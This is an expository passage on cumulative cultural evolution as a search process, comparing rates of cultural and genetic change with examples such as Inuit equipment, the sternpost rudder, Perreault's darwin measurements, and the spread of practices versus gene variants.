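# Cumulative cultural evolution as a search process between genetic selection and deliberate design

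## What cumulative culture is and in what sense it searches

Cumulative culture is the stock of skills, tools and institutions that people learn from one another and improve over generations, beyond what any person could invent alone. In *Cumulative Culture*, Derex (2026) uses the term for norms, languages and bodies of knowledge such as medicine, as well as material technology.

Foragers' equipment is a common example. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, in *The cultural evolution of technology*, describe how the Central Inuit of the Canadian Arctic survived the winter with sewn caribou-skin clothing, snow houses heated by soapstone lamps that burned seal fat, and harpoons made of several pieces for hunting seals at their breathing holes. In the 1840s a British expedition under Sir John Franklin spent two winters stuck in the ice of the same region, the second on King William Island, an area rich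 in game where Inuit had lived for centuries. Every member died of starvation and scurvy. Boyd and colleagues treat the disaster as one run of an experiment that stranded explorers have repeated many times, in which people with the same mental abilities as the locals, and every reason to use them, fail to work out how to live there. The expedition's failure suggests that intelligence and two years are not enough to develop such techniques, though it cannot prove that no individual could ever invent a kayak.

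No gene codes for this equipment, and nobody designed it as a whole. It came from a process that lies between genetic selection and deliberate design. In genetic selection, a population's genes change because some variants leave more offspring than others. In deliberate design, someone changes a thing using a model that predicts the result before anyone tries it. The process in between is evidence of how fast complex things can improve and how little anyone needs to understand for that to happen. This evidence also bears on forecasts about AI, since some of them treat AI-driven improvement as the next process in the series.

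### Variation, testing and retention

A search process is any process that produces variants, tests them and keeps the better ones, whether or not anything in it has a goal. In 1960 the American psychologist Donald Campbell gave the idea its best-known form, called "blind variation and selective retention". Cziko (1995), in *The Development and Functioning of Thought*, lists what Campbell thought such a process needs: a mechanism that introduces variation, a consistent process of selection, and a mechanism that preserves or spreads the selected variants. Campbell added that producing variants conflicts with preserving them, so a working system has to compromise.

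A growing crystal shows both the tension and the absence of any goal. Molecules in a solution move about at random, and those that reach the crystal's surface in the right position stay there. If the solution is too hot, no molecules stay attached, and near absolute zero no new ones arrive. Bickhard and Campbell (2003), in *Variations in Variation and Selection*, use this case to argue that variation and selection explain fit in general, far beyond biology. They reason that if a process regularly meets some requirement, it does so either by luck or because something guided it. Luck does not explain a regularity, and guidance that works is itself a case of fit, so it must be explained by earlier selection.

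This argument explains an engineer's foresight, perhaps too easily, as the product of past trial and error. It doesn't specify how much trial and error a well-informed engineer still has to do today. Cziko reports that Campbell did no psychological experiments on the theory and admitted that it was very hard to test.

The word "blind" has caused much of the quarrelling. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, points out that Campbell never required variants to be random, and that he later tried to replace "blind" with "unjustified". What matters is whether the person who produces a variant already knows that it will work. Simonton turns this into a number. Let *p* be the probability that someone comes up with an idea straight away, *u* its eventual usefulness, and *v* how far the person knew of that usefulness beforehand, each on a scale from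 0 to 1. The "sightedness" of the idea is then

*s* = *p* × *u* × *v*.

An expert's routine answer scores 1 for foresight. An idea that was unlikely to occur to anyone (*p* = 0.1), turned out very useful (*u* = 0.9) and rested on an informed hunch (*v* = 0.5) scores only 0.045. Nobody can measure these quantities with much precision, since they exist inside one person's head. But the formula treats foresight as a matter of degree, which suits culture well because much cultural change is guided variation, in which learners alter a practice on purpose, or with some idea of what will help, before they pass it on.

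### What keeping partial results saves

If a lock has ten dials with ten positions each, and the only available test is whether it opens, a searcher may have to try all 10¹⁰ combinations, which takes more than three hundred years at one per second. If each dial clicks at its correct position, the searcher can find the right setting for one dial, keep it and move on to the next. This takes at most 10 × 10 = 100 trials, or less than two minutes at the same rate.

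The example is a smaller version of one in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), by the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon. His safe had a hundred settings per dial, and the clicks cut the average search from fifty billion billion trials to five hundred.

A click tests one part separately and also marks that part as worth keeping. Simon's parable of two watchmakers shows the effect of keeping without testing, because both men already know exactly how to build their watches of about 1,000 parts. Tempus's unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever he puts it down to answer the telephone. Hora builds stable units of ten parts and joins ten of those into a larger unit, so he loses only a little work at each call. Simon estimated that, with a one-in-a-hundred chance of interruption as each part is added, Tempus would take about four thousand times as long per watch as Hora. He cautioned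 that, for biology, the safe may exaggerate the time saved and the watches probably understate it.

Most real problems fall between the silent lock and the clicking one, because the value of one feature depends on others. If the dials work in groups, and a group clicks only when all its dials are right, the difficulty depends on the size of the groups. Ten dials in five pairs take at most 5 × 10² = 500 trials, while the same dials in two groups of five take up to 2 × 10⁵ = 200,000, because the searcher must get five dials right together instead of two. Simon called the favourable case a "nearly decomposable" system, one whose parts interact strongly within each subsystem and weakly across subsystems. He thought such systems were common in nature, partly because things built from stable pieces are the ones that have had time to evolve.

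Much of technology is harder to search than even the grouped lock, where a correct dial stays correct. A better part can perform worse until the rest of the design changes, as happened with the ship's rudder. Medieval Mediterranean ships steered with long rudders mounted on their sides, which became unwieldy as ships grew; Boyd and colleagues mention one that was 18 metres long and weighed 11,000 kilograms. In the fourteenth century, Mediterranean shipbuilders began to adopt a rudder hinged to the sternpost, the upright timber at the back of the hull. On the rounded sterns of the time, it sat in turbulent water and produced much less turning force than the side rudders had, so it would have failed a test of steering alone on existing hulls. Over the next several centuries, builders added masts so that the sails could help with steering, straightened the sternpost and narrowed the hull in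 front of the rudder.

### Four search processes

Culture has the same three-part structure as genetic selection, design, and individual learning, which is one animal's trial and error during its own life. The four processes differ in what fills each part.

| Process | What varies | What tests it | What stores the result | Length of a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic selection | Genes, through mutation and recombination | Survival and reproduction | DNA | One generation: minutes in some bacteria, decades in people |
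| Individual learning | One animal's behaviour | Success or failure in that animal's experience | That animal's memory | Seconds to years |
| Cumulative culture | Practices and artefacts, through copying errors, accidents and guided variation | Visible results, and sometimes the survival of the people who use them | Other people's memories, artefacts, writing | Days to a human generation |
| Deliberate design | Plans and models | The model's prediction, then a trial of the thing itself | Drawings, theories, records | Minutes for a calculation, often years for a finished product |

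Campbell's own division was finer. Cziko lists eleven levels, from genetic adaptation through habit, imitation and language up to science. At many of them, a trial that takes less effort or risk replaces one that takes more. A blind man who taps ahead with a cane, for example, is still groping for the door, but he can find the stairs without falling down them.

Culture, unlike genes, passes on what people have learned. Richerson and Boyd (2000), in *Evolution*, describe it as a system for the inheritance of acquired variation: one person works something out through hard effort, and others imitate it with much less. People also choose what to inherit. They can copy the people or methods that seem to have done best (payoff-biased copying), and they can modify what they copied. Selection also acts on culture without anyone choosing. Richerson and Boyd's example is a habit of drinking and driving.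 Crashes remove drivers with the habit from the pool of people others might imitate, just as they remove the drivers' genes.

In the definition of a search process, "better" therefore means better by whatever test is operating. In culture, some of the tests are innate pleasures and pains, with odd results. Richerson and Boyd note that many cuisines have come to depend on spices that cause pain. A practice can spread because people like it or admire those who follow it, even if it doesn't help them survive or have more children.

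The processes in the table also depend on one another. Culture builds on individuals' discoveries, and a designer's model consists largely of things other people worked out and taught.

### From Mandeville to the ratchet

Derex traces the observation to the philosopher Bernard Mandeville, who in 1714 credited innovation to time and collective effort more often than to individual genius. Formal theory came much later. Campbell extended his scheme from thought to whole societies in 1965, and in 1973 Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman published a first mathematical model of cultural change. Their 1981 book and Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's 1985 book gave the field its mathematical framework. The models use a method from population biology, which is to list every process that can make a cultural variant more or less common and calculate the combined effect over many generations.

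Michael Tomasello and colleagues introduced the term "cumulative culture" in 1993 to explain why human repertoires are so much larger than those of other animals. Tomasello compared the process to a ratchet, a toothed device that lets a wheel turn in only one direction. *What is cumulative cultural evolution?* (Mesoudi and Thornton, 2018) quotes a passage in which someone invents a primitive version of a tool, a later user improves it, and others adopt the improved version, perhaps unchanged for many generations, until another person modifies it again. The ratchet comparison illustrates how improvements are retained, but it doesn't explain where they come from or how much their makers understood, which researchers still dispute.

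Some researchers doubt that the process matters as much as this history implies. Mesoudi and Thornton describe one school that focuses on traditions people find intuitively attractive and could reconstruct alone, and some evolutionary psychologists who attribute complex human behaviour to genes and individual intelligence. Inuit equipment and the fate of Franklin's men are hard for either view to explain.

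### Accumulated improvement or open-endedness

Researchers disagree about how to define cumulative culture. Mesoudi and Thornton propose four minimum conditions: an individual's behaviour changes, others learn the new behaviour socially, the behaviour improves performance, and the sequence repeats, producing further improvements. The first three are the parts of a search process, and the fourth requires that process to repeat. The conditions exclude a trick that nobody learns from its inventor, as well as fashions in first names, which change without improving.

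Homing pigeons meet all four conditions. In an experiment by Takao Sasaki and Dora Biro that Mesoudi and Thornton review, a pigeon learned a route home over twelve flights and then flew it twelve times with an inexperienced partner. The experimenters then repeatedly replaced the more experienced bird with a new one, for five "generations". By the end, the chains' routes were shorter than those of lone birds or unchanging pairs that had made the same number of flights.

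If pigeons have cumulative culture, accumulation cannot be what makes human culture unusual. Morgan and Feldman (2024) draw that conclusion in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, after comparing human culture with animal cultures and with forms of biological inheritance other than genes. ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024) cites humpback whale songs that grow more complex over time and chimpanzee tool use that dates back thousands, perhaps millions, of years. Morgan argues that such systems accumulate changes until they run into constraints and stop, whereas human culture "never has to stop" (quoted in SciTechDaily).

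Derex had already offered a mechanism for the difference. *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* (2022) distinguishes refining a tool that exploits known physical, chemical or biological effects from finding new effects to exploit. A bowyer who shapes a better bow still relies on the springiness of wood, whereas the first compass-maker used a new effect, magnetism. Refinement stops when a tool is about as good as its principle allows, so Derex argues that the open-ended part of human culture is the discovery of new effects.

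Researchers disagree about whether animal culture accumulates at all. *The transition from animal to human culture* takes the older view that animal traditions spread and persist but generally do not improve. Rising complexity is also a poor way to define human cumulative culture, though many authors use it. *Complexity and technological evolution* objects that the usual evidence, growing counts of scientific achievements and new machines descended from old ones, does not show that technologies have become more complex.

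Chimpanzees' use of stones to crack nuts is a good test of the definitions. The practice has variants, chimpanzees learn to use tools, and a cracked nut is more useful to them than a whole one. But it is doubtful that the practice has improved repeatedly. Its great age shows only that it has persisted. In experiments, chimpanzees have sometimes switched to a more efficient technique after watching others, but Mesoudi and Thornton note that those studies did not look for repeated improvement. Another experiment gave chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys a three-stage puzzle with more desirable food at each stage, and they failed to build on what they had learned to reach the higher stages. On present evidence, nut-cracking is an uncertain case of accumulated improvement and a poor candidate for open-endedness.

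The American felling axe easily meets the first definition. European trade axes of the seventeenth century had a light, rounded back, which made them hard to swing accurately and useless as hammers. Over the eighteenth century, North American blacksmiths gradually gave the head a heavier, flattened back that fixed both problems. Yet the axe on its own looks about as bounded as the pigeons' route, since it is a single object approaching a good shape along a single line of descent.

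The sternpost rudder meets both definitions, because it drew on other traditions and changed them. Boyd and colleagues think it probably combined a fixed side rudder from Norse trading ships with iron hinges developed for castle and cathedral doors, and adopting it then gave shipbuilders new reasons to change sails and hulls. Open-endedness therefore seems to be a property of a whole repertoire of traditions, from which people can borrow parts, and not necessarily of each tradition in it.

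This limits what measurements of cultural speed can capture. Archaeologists can track the dimensions of a pot or a spear point through time and compare their rate of change with that of a jawbone. This comparison measures change along a scale fixed in advance, but not how often a population finds something new worth improving. Theory had the same gap when Mesoudi and Thornton reviewed it, because no model had properly explored traits that change their purpose or inventions that create new standards of success.

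## How much faster culture changes than genes

To compare a pot with a jawbone, researchers need a unit that suits both. Biologists have one, the darwin, which expresses how fast a measurement changes in proportion to its own size. If the average length or thickness of something is *x*₁ at the start of an interval and *x*₂ at the end, then

rate in darwins = ln(*x*₂ / *x*₁) / Δ*t*

where ln is the natural logarithm and Δ*t* is the interval in millions of years. A trait that grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.718) in a million years changes at one darwin. Only proportions matter, so a glass bead that grows from 5 to 6 millimetres in a century and a longhouse that grows from 20 to 24 metres in the same time both change at about 1,800 darwins. Comparisons usually ignore the sign, so that shrinking counts as much as growing.

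A rate in darwins depends on whether size is measured as a length or a volume. An object that becomes 10% larger in every direction gains 33% in volume, and in darwins its volume changes three times as fast as its length. *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (Perreault, 2012), which seems to be the first systematic comparison of cultural and biological rates, avoids this problem by using only one-dimensional measurements of artefacts. It uses darwins rather than haldanes, which measure change in standard deviations per generation, because archaeologists often don't report standard deviations and it is unclear how long a generation lasts for artefacts such as pots.

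### Why measured rates fall as the interval grows

Suppose the potters of a village make pots with walls 10 millimetres thick. Ten years later the average is 11 millimetres, and 100 years after the start it is back down to 10.2. Over the first decade the rate is ln(1.1) / 0.00001, or about 9,500 darwins. Over the whole century it is ln(1.02) / 0.0001, or about 200. Both rates are correct, though the first is almost fifty times the second.

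Biologists find the same pattern in animals, and Perreault gives two main reasons for it. First, a long interval is likely to contain reversals, as well as fast and slow spells that average out. Second, a body part can only change so much in size and still work, however much time passes. Once a jaw has settled near the size that suits the animal, further years lengthen the interval but add almost nothing to the measured change, so the calculated rate falls.

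Rates of cultural change come out lower when they are measured over longer intervals, which makes recent change look faster than it was. Decay and disturbance thin out the older archaeological record, so the gaps between measurable finds get longer further back in time. In Perreault's data, a change ten times as old as another has a rate about 44% lower on average. He thinks these longer intervals could explain why material culture seems to have changed faster and faster towards the present.

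### Artefacts and animal bodies

It was not obvious beforehand that culture would change faster than animals' bodies. Japanese smiths made swords by essentially the same steps for nearly 700 years, while biologists have watched the bodies of Darwin's finches, a group of birds on the Galápagos Islands, change from one year to the next. Perreault compared 573 rates of change from the archaeological literature, most of them North American, with 503 rates for living and fossil animals. The archaeological rates cover the lengths of stone points, the thickness of pot walls, the depths of pit houses and the height of printers' type.

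The simple averages were 4,709 darwins for artefacts and 3,187 for animals, but these combine rates measured over short and long intervals. Perreault therefore fitted a line to each set, relating the logarithm of the rate to the logarithm of the interval, and compared the two lines at the same interval. His model also allowed for many of the rates coming from the same few studies.

| Interval | Artefacts (darwins) | Animals (darwins) | Typical change in an artefact | Typical change in an animal |
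|---|---|---|---|---|
| About a month | 76,104 | 76,104 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 year | 21,989 | 14,707 | 2.2% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 years | 349 | 61 | 42% | 6% |

The percentages come from solving the formula for the amount of change. Over a thousand years, 348.5 darwins times 0.001 million years is 0.3485, and *e* to that power is 1.417, an increase of about 42%. Artefacts change 1.5 times as fast as animals over one year and 5.7 times as fast over a thousand.

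On both lines, change grows much more slowly than the time interval. Lengthening the interval from one year to a thousand multiplies the change in an artefact, measured in logarithms, by about 16, and the change in an animal by about 4. A dimension that changed at random, with each year's step independent of the last, would typically multiply its change by about 32, the square root of a thousand. The usual artefact dimension therefore seems to go back and forth within limits that are looser than those on animal bodies, and does not move steadily in one direction. Because the lines pool many different traits, a particular tool could still have changed steadily in one direction for centuries.

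The comparison has biases in both directions. Some of the quick changes in animals may not be genetic, since the same genes can produce different bodies in different surroundings. This would make genetic selection look faster over short intervals than it is. Archaeologists also tend to miss the fastest cultural changes. When one style of pot abruptly replaces another, they often cannot tell whether the potters changed their habits or new people moved in, and Perreault used only sequences from places where the same population appeared to remain. On the other hand, some of his sources were guides to dating sites by their tobacco pipes or window glass. Archaeologists choose such traits because they change, so the sample may leave out many traits that hardly changed.

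Perreault repeated the analysis using change per generation instead of per year, assuming 20 years for a human generation and leaving out the fossils, whose generation times he could not estimate well. Culture then changed faster at every interval, even those shorter than a human generation. The size of the lead depends heavily on the unit of time. Against an animal that breeds once a year, a 1.5-fold lead per year becomes a 30-fold lead per generation, only because a human generation lasts 20 times as long. Perreault concludes that culture lets people change on the time scale of short-lived species while keeping the benefits of a long life, such as a large brain and a long childhood.

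### Songs, novels and cars

Modern culture might be expected to widen the gap. In 2020 Lambert, Leroi and colleagues published a study in *Nature Human Behaviour* that found no gap at all. Scientific American's *Pop Culture's Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution* describes their four collections:

- 17,094 hit songs from the American Hot 100 chart, 1960 to 2010
- 2,210 models of fossil-fuel car on the American market, 1950 to 2010
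- 2,203 novels from the United States, England and Ireland, 1840 to 1890
- 170,577 clinical articles from the *British Medical Journal*, 1960 to 2008

The team tracked many traits in each collection over time. For songs, these included loud guitars and smooth harmonies, and for cars, engine power and the distance between the axles. For novels and articles, the team measured how common various topics were, such as grief or the English aristocracy. They compared the rates of change with those from long-term field studies of Darwin's finches, a snail and two kinds of moth, and found that culture and the animals changed at about the same speed.

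Armand Leroi, an evolutionary biologist at Imperial College London, sums up the music result as "the songs change but the music kind of stays the same". Loud guitars go out of fashion, then sound fresh again a few years later and return to the charts. He and his colleagues suspect that audiences like a moderate amount of novelty, which leads producers back towards a familiar style that itself changes slowly.

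The choice of animals weakens the conclusion. Biologists had followed these species in the hope of seeing evolution happen within a few decades, and Lambert and colleagues treat them as close to the upper limit of how fast animals evolve. Culture could therefore match the pace of a Galápagos finch and still evolve much faster than the average animal, which is roughly what Perreault's wider sample suggests. The comparison also left out some of the fastest-changing parts of culture. Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020) reports that Leroi admitted the team had no data on computers or mobile phones, which he expects would have evolved very fast compared with any animal. The car sample included only fossil-fuel models, so it could not show any switch to electric motors.

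Perreault also objected to comparing culture with animals whose generations last about a year. He told Inside Science that the relevant comparison is with a species that reproduces as slowly as people do. Moths would evolve far more slowly if they lived as long as humans, so a culture that changes as fast as moths do is changing much faster than human genes. Leroi accepted that even the slowest of his cultural objects evolve faster than human biology, but he thought the comparison with short-lived animals was fair because songs have short generations too. If a song's offspring are the songs it inspires, a year is a reasonable average for writing, producing and releasing them.

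Perreault's measure of time is the right one for asking what culture did for the human species, which could otherwise adapt only once every couple of decades. Leroi's is better for asking how much a practice changes each time someone copies it. If his estimate of one year per round of copying is about right, pop songs change roughly as much per round as fast-evolving moths do per generation, and culture changes faster than human genes mostly because it is copied more often. But that estimate is only a plausible guess for songs, and the figure for novels or cars could be quite different.

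### The spread of people over the globe

Perreault (2026), in *Cultural evolution accelerated human range expansion*, studied the range of places where people manage to live, a much larger subject than stone points or pop songs. ASU News' *How humans took over the planet* outlines the method. Perreault compiled range maps for nearly 6,000 species of land mammal and combined them into genera, families and orders, the increasingly large groups into which biologists sort related species. He then modelled how the size of a group's range relates to three signs of how much the group has evolved: its age, its number of species and the variety of its body sizes. He used these relationships to estimate how much evolution a typical group of mammals would need to cover as much land as people do.

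The answer was about 88 million years and some 2,200 species, more than a third as many as he had mapped, with very large differences in body size among them. *Homo sapiens* covered the same area in about 300,000 years and remained a single species. Dividing 88 million by 300,000 gives about 293, the source of the figure in the Scientific American headline *Humans conquered the planet 300 times faster than genetic evolution can explain*.

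People now live on about 132 million square kilometres of land. Soberón and Ceballos (2011), in *Species Richness and Range Size of the Terrestrial Mammals of the World*, mapped 3,617 mammals on a grid of 10,000-square-kilometre cells. On average, a species occurred in one of every 76 land cells, or about 2.2 million square kilometres. The typical species has a smaller range, because a few widespread ones raise the average and a coarse grid exaggerates small ranges. The gray wolf comes closest to the human range, with about half as much land.

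No single group of people can live everywhere, though. Perreault points out that hunter-gatherers from the Kalahari might not last long in Greenland, nor Inuit in the Kalahari. He also compared the territories of cultural groups with the ranges of mammal species, to see whether culture lets people specialise more finely. A passage from the paper, quoted in the World Socialist Web Site's *How humans' capacity for cultural adaptation allowed them to spread* (2026), explains why culture should have this effect. New species usually need isolation, or interbreeding blurs the differences between them, but cultural groups, whose members share a language and close social ties, can keep their own techniques while living beside neighbours who use different ones.

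The figure of 88 million years is the typical age of mammal groups with very wide ranges, which is not necessarily the time a group needs to spread that far. The wolf covers half the human range as a single species, so a lineage can spread widely without splitting into a thousand species. Age is also only weakly related to range size. *Evolutionary age correlates with range size across plants and animals*, which covers 26,345 lineages, reports that older species have larger ranges, with a standardised effect of only 0.16. Perreault studied whole groups of species, where the link may be tighter, and he also used two other indicators. Even so, "tens of millions of years" is a better reading of the estimate than 88 million.

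The ratio also depends on the starting date. 88 million years is only 44 times as long as the roughly two million years since early members of the genus *Homo* were making stone tools, but nearly 1,500 times as long as the 60,000 or so years since modern humans moved into Eurasia. Perreault's choice of 300,000 years, the approximate age of the species, lies between these and is easy to defend, but it leaves out the long period in which the capacity for culture evolved.

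Comparing people with other mammals also does not isolate the effect of culture. Alex Mesoudi, who studies cultural evolution at the University of Exeter, told Scientific American that culture was probably a key to human success, but that the decisive ingredient could turn out to be cooperation, language, individual intellect or a combination of them. Statistics cannot separate these explanations because only one species has spread so widely. The explanations also overlap, since Perreault counts norms of cooperation among the things that people pass on culturally. Franklin's expedition helps a little to separate them, since his men died despite having language, a chain of command and ordinary human intelligence.

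### Why the answers run from 1.5 to 300

Much of the gap between the two Perreault studies arises because one measures speed and the other measures waiting time. The figure of 1.5 compares how far artefacts and animals change in the same year, while the figure of 300 compares how long people and other mammals take to reach the same result. The two ratios would be equal if change happened at constant speeds, but they differ when change slows down as it accumulates.

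In the 2012 data, artefacts change 5.7 times as fast as animals over a thousand years. But according to the fitted line, an animal dimension would need nearly five million years, almost 5,000 times as long, to change by the 42% that an artefact manages in a thousand. The wait is so long because animals change only about four times as much over an interval a thousand times longer. A small error in the slope of the line would alter this estimate a great deal. For the change that artefacts make in one year, animals would need about seven. The ratio of waiting times therefore runs from about 7 to about 5,000, depending on the interval, and 300 is well within that range.

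The remaining disagreement comes from what each study measured. A dimension of a tool is one narrow trait, and most tools stop working if they become much larger or smaller. The topics of novels and the sounds of songs can vary more freely, but audiences keep them close to what is familiar, and Lambert and colleagues compared them with animals that evolve unusually fast. The human geographic range reflects thousands of practices at once. An Inuit family needed clothing, lamps, snow houses and harpoons to spend a winter on the ice, and living there counts as a single success that depends on all of them. A measure of this kind should give the largest number even if no single practice changed especially fast.

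### Change and improvement

A rate in darwins measures how fast a dimension changes, regardless of whether the change is an improvement. Clay pipe stems in New England changed at between 3,364 and 6,372 darwins, but those rates don't measure whether the later pipes were better to smoke. If a hunter replaced a stone arrowhead with a steel one of the same length, the rate of change in length would be zero. Perreault did not try to separate useful changes from neutral ones, which is difficult for both artefacts and animals, and relied instead on a large and varied sample.

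Improvement is even harder to see in the medical articles. Lambert and colleagues found that the journal's general topics in recent decades were often the same as fifty years earlier. An article on heart disease from 2008 can therefore count as the same kind as one from 1960, although treatments had improved greatly in between. Thomas Talhelm, a behavioural scientist at the University of Chicago, told Scientific American that the study's answer may depend entirely on what one counts as evolution or as a breakthrough.

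The geographic range of humans comes closest to measuring improvement, because people who settle in a desert or on the tundra must have found techniques that work there. But it shows only the outcome and the time taken, not how many techniques people tried first.

That number matters for judging a search process because a search can produce more improvements per year by making either better trials or more of them. If a thousand people each try combinations on their own copy of a lock, one of them will probably find the right combination much sooner than a person working alone, even though none of them guesses any better. *Increasing Evolvability Considered as a Large-Scale Trend in Evolution* raises this problem for claims that culture is accelerating, since recent history may contain more innovations simply because it contains more innovators. Recent history is also better recorded, and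 there is no agreed rule for how important a novelty must be to count.

*Cultural Evolution as a Non-Stationary Stochastic Process* (2016) questions the use of calendar time to measure cultural change. It argues that years are a reasonable unit for genes because mutations arise at a roughly constant rate. In culture, the number of people and the contact between them have grown enormously, so a year in a modern city contains far more events that could change a practice than a year in a Neolithic village. Cultural change would look much slower today if time were measured by the number of such events. The paper gives no corrected figures and acknowledges that this rescaling would be very difficult.

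Genetic selection needs the same correction. Every moth in a population is a trial of a slightly different set of genes, so one generation can contain many thousands of trials, most of which don't show up in the average wing colour that a biologist records. Failed artefacts are even harder to count, because archaeologists mostly dig up things that people kept making. North American blacksmiths took roughly a century to correct the faults of the European trade axe. Nobody knows how many heads they forged in that time, or how many alterations they tried and gave up, so it is impossible to tell whether they searched more skilfully than selection does or only more often.

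## Why innovations arise and spread faster than mutations

A new gene variant can help only people who descend from its first carrier, so it spreads no faster than families grow. Anyone who watches or asks can learn a new practice. If a potter finds a better way to stack a kiln, her neighbours can copy it within days, including those older than her.

### Who passes what to whom

Fogarty and Otto (2024), in *Signatures of selection with cultural interference*, distinguish three routes of cultural transmission: vertical, from parents to children; oblique, from older people to younger ones who aren't their children; and horizontal, between peers. Human genes take only the vertical route. Young chimpanzees learn in nearly the same way, picking up important ways of getting food almost entirely from their mothers. Human children first learn from parents and playmates, but Richerson and Boyd (2020),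 in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture*, describe how older children then seek out skilled adults outside the family.

How fast a behaviour spreads depends heavily on who learns it from whom. *The reach of gene–culture coevolution in animals* describes traditions passed between peers as highly changeable, and those passed from parent to offspring as potentially very stable. Minnows learn from one another to recognise a predator in much less than a generation, whereas a skill passed only from mother to daughter can spread only as fast as daughters are born.

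*Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution* (Waring and Wood, 2025) defines a cultural generation as the average time between learning something and passing it on. This can be seconds for a piece of news, and is probably most of a decade for a craft that takes ten years to master.

People can also change their practices during their lives, but not the genes they inherited. A potter who fires a kiln once a month for forty years has 480 chances to try something different, and to go back if the pots crack, while her whole life counts as only one trial in genetic selection.

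A better gene variant spreads because people without it leave fewer descendants. Payoff-biased copying avoids much of this loss, since people without a better practice can adopt it. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2010), in *Gene–Culture Coevolution in the Age of Genomics*, point out that an improvement can sometimes spread through a whole population within one generation, provided people can judge which practice, or which person, is doing well. When they can't, they may use rougher guides, such as copying the majority or someone with prestige.

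Payoff-biased copying does little to spread an innovation that has just appeared. The strength of this bias depends on how many variants a learner can compare, and almost nobody encounters a method that one person in 10,000 uses. Conformity, a disproportionate tendency to copy the most common behaviour, further hinders the spread of a rare practice, even if it is better than the common one.

### Where new variants come from

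Guided variation helps most at this early stage. Richerson and Boyd argue that when conditions change, many people may work out adjustments for themselves, which gives everyone else something to compare and copy. For example, several potters who have trouble with damp clay may each independently start adding sand to it.

Mutations, by contrast, do not become more likely when they would be useful. A population that meets a new problem must rely on variants it already has or wait for new ones, as *The fundamentals of cultural adaptation* notes. Waring and Wood cite a rate of 0.5 × 10⁻⁹ mutations per DNA base per year. Ten thousand people carry 20,000 copies of each gene, so a particular change to a particular base should turn up among them about once in 100,000 years. Most new mutations then disappear by chance while only a few people carry them. A standard approximation gives a variant with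 a 2% advantage about a 4% chance of surviving this stage, so the average wait for one that survives is about 2.5 million years.

That figure is for one exact mutation in one small population. The wait is often far shorter because different mutations can solve the same problem, a larger population produces more of them, and the right variant may already be present. Nobody has a comparable figure for useful inventions. Waring and Wood list a cultural mutation rate of 11%, but a rate of change in practices isn't directly comparable to a rate for one base, and it doesn't show how many of the changes were useful.

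Culture also makes it easier to combine variants. Useful mutations that arise in separate families can combine only if descendants of both families have children together. A helpful variant may also sit close to a harmful one on the same chromosome, which makes it hard for selection to favour one without the other. But a fisherman can copy one neighbour's net and another's boat without adopting their other habits. The makers of the sternpost rudder probably also borrowed its parts from different sources.

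A society can even adopt an innovation from another continent. A few centuries ago, American sweet potatoes that tolerate cool weather reached the highlands of New Guinea. Richerson and colleagues describe a population explosion and a burst of social and economic innovation that then occurred in several highland societies. The highlanders did not have to domesticate the plant themselves because farmers in the Americas had already done so.

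### A gene and a practice in the same population

Suppose a gene variant gives each copy of itself a 2% advantage per generation in a population of 10,000. Its odds, meaning the number of copies with the variant divided by the number without it, grow by a factor of about 1.02 each generation, so the natural logarithm of the odds rises by about *s* = 0.02. A new mutation starts at odds of roughly 1 to 20,000 and has almost finished spreading at 20,000 to 1. The logarithm therefore has to rise by 2 ln(2*N*), where *N* is the number of people, and the time this takes is

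*t* ≈ (2/*s*) ln(2*N*) = (2/0.02) × ln(20,000) ≈ 990 generations,

or about 25,000 years if a generation lasts 25 years.

Now suppose that a practice has a 20% copying advantage per year among the same 10,000 people. Each person counts once, because people don't carry two copies of a practice:

*t* ≈ (2/0.2) × ln(10,000) ≈ 92 years.

The practice spreads about 270 times as fast, but this gap follows from the assumed rates. A round of copying lasts one year instead of 25, which contributes a factor of 25. The advantage per round is ten times as large, which contributes a factor of 10. The difference between 20,000 copies and 10,000 people adds only 8%. The length of a round therefore does the most, and changing it or the advantage alters the result for the practice a great deal:

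| Advantage per round of copying | A round takes 25 years | A round takes 1 year |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 23,000 years | 920 years |
| 20% | 2,300 years | 92 years |

A practice with a 2% advantage that people learn only from their parents spreads hardly faster than the gene. Population size has little effect because the time a practice takes to spread grows only with the logarithm of population size. Among ten million people, the practice with the 20% yearly advantage would take 161 years to spread instead of 92.

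Waring and Wood compare the two kinds of inheritance with the breeder's equation, which biologists use to predict how a trait responds to selection. Divided by the length of a generation, it reads

rate of change = *h*²*S* / *G*

where *h*² is the share of the differences between individuals that they inherit, *S* is how far the chosen parents or models differ from the average, and *G* is the generation time. They think culture can do better on all three. The case for a shorter *G* is strong, at least for practices that spread between peers. The case for a larger *S* is less certain, because a person who learns from many models dilutes the influence of the best one, though choosing models carefully works the other way. Cultural *h*² varies too, since learners make mistakes but teachers can correct them.

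The estimate of 92 years also depends on the advantage staying at 20% throughout, but payoff-biased copying is weak when a practice is rare. Guided variation can partly offset this. If 100 people discover the practice independently, it starts at 1% of the population and takes about 69 years. Genes sometimes get a similar head start when selection begins to favour a variant that many people already carry.

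The assumed 2% advantage is better founded than the 20% one, because geneticists have measured many values of about that size. The 20% is a round number, and a practice with little visible benefit could have a much smaller advantage or none.

### Milk

Dairying created a problem that both cultural and genetic changes later solved. Most mammals lose much of their ability to digest lactose, the sugar in milk, after weaning. People who stop making enough lactase, the enzyme that breaks lactose down, can get cramps and diarrhoea from fresh milk. Others keep making the enzyme as adults, a trait known as lactase persistence. In Europe, this trait comes mainly from a single change in the DNA that controls the lactase gene.

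The cultural solution is to remove lactose before anyone consumes the milk. Bacteria in souring milk turn some of the lactose into lactic acid, and cheese-makers drain off much of the rest with the whey. *Determination of Milk Products in Ceramic Vessels of Corded Ware Culture* notes that even people without lactase activity can digest naturally fermented milk, and that fermentation needs no complicated technique. Milk left in a warm pot sours by itself, so people may only have had to notice that sour milk upset their stomachs less.

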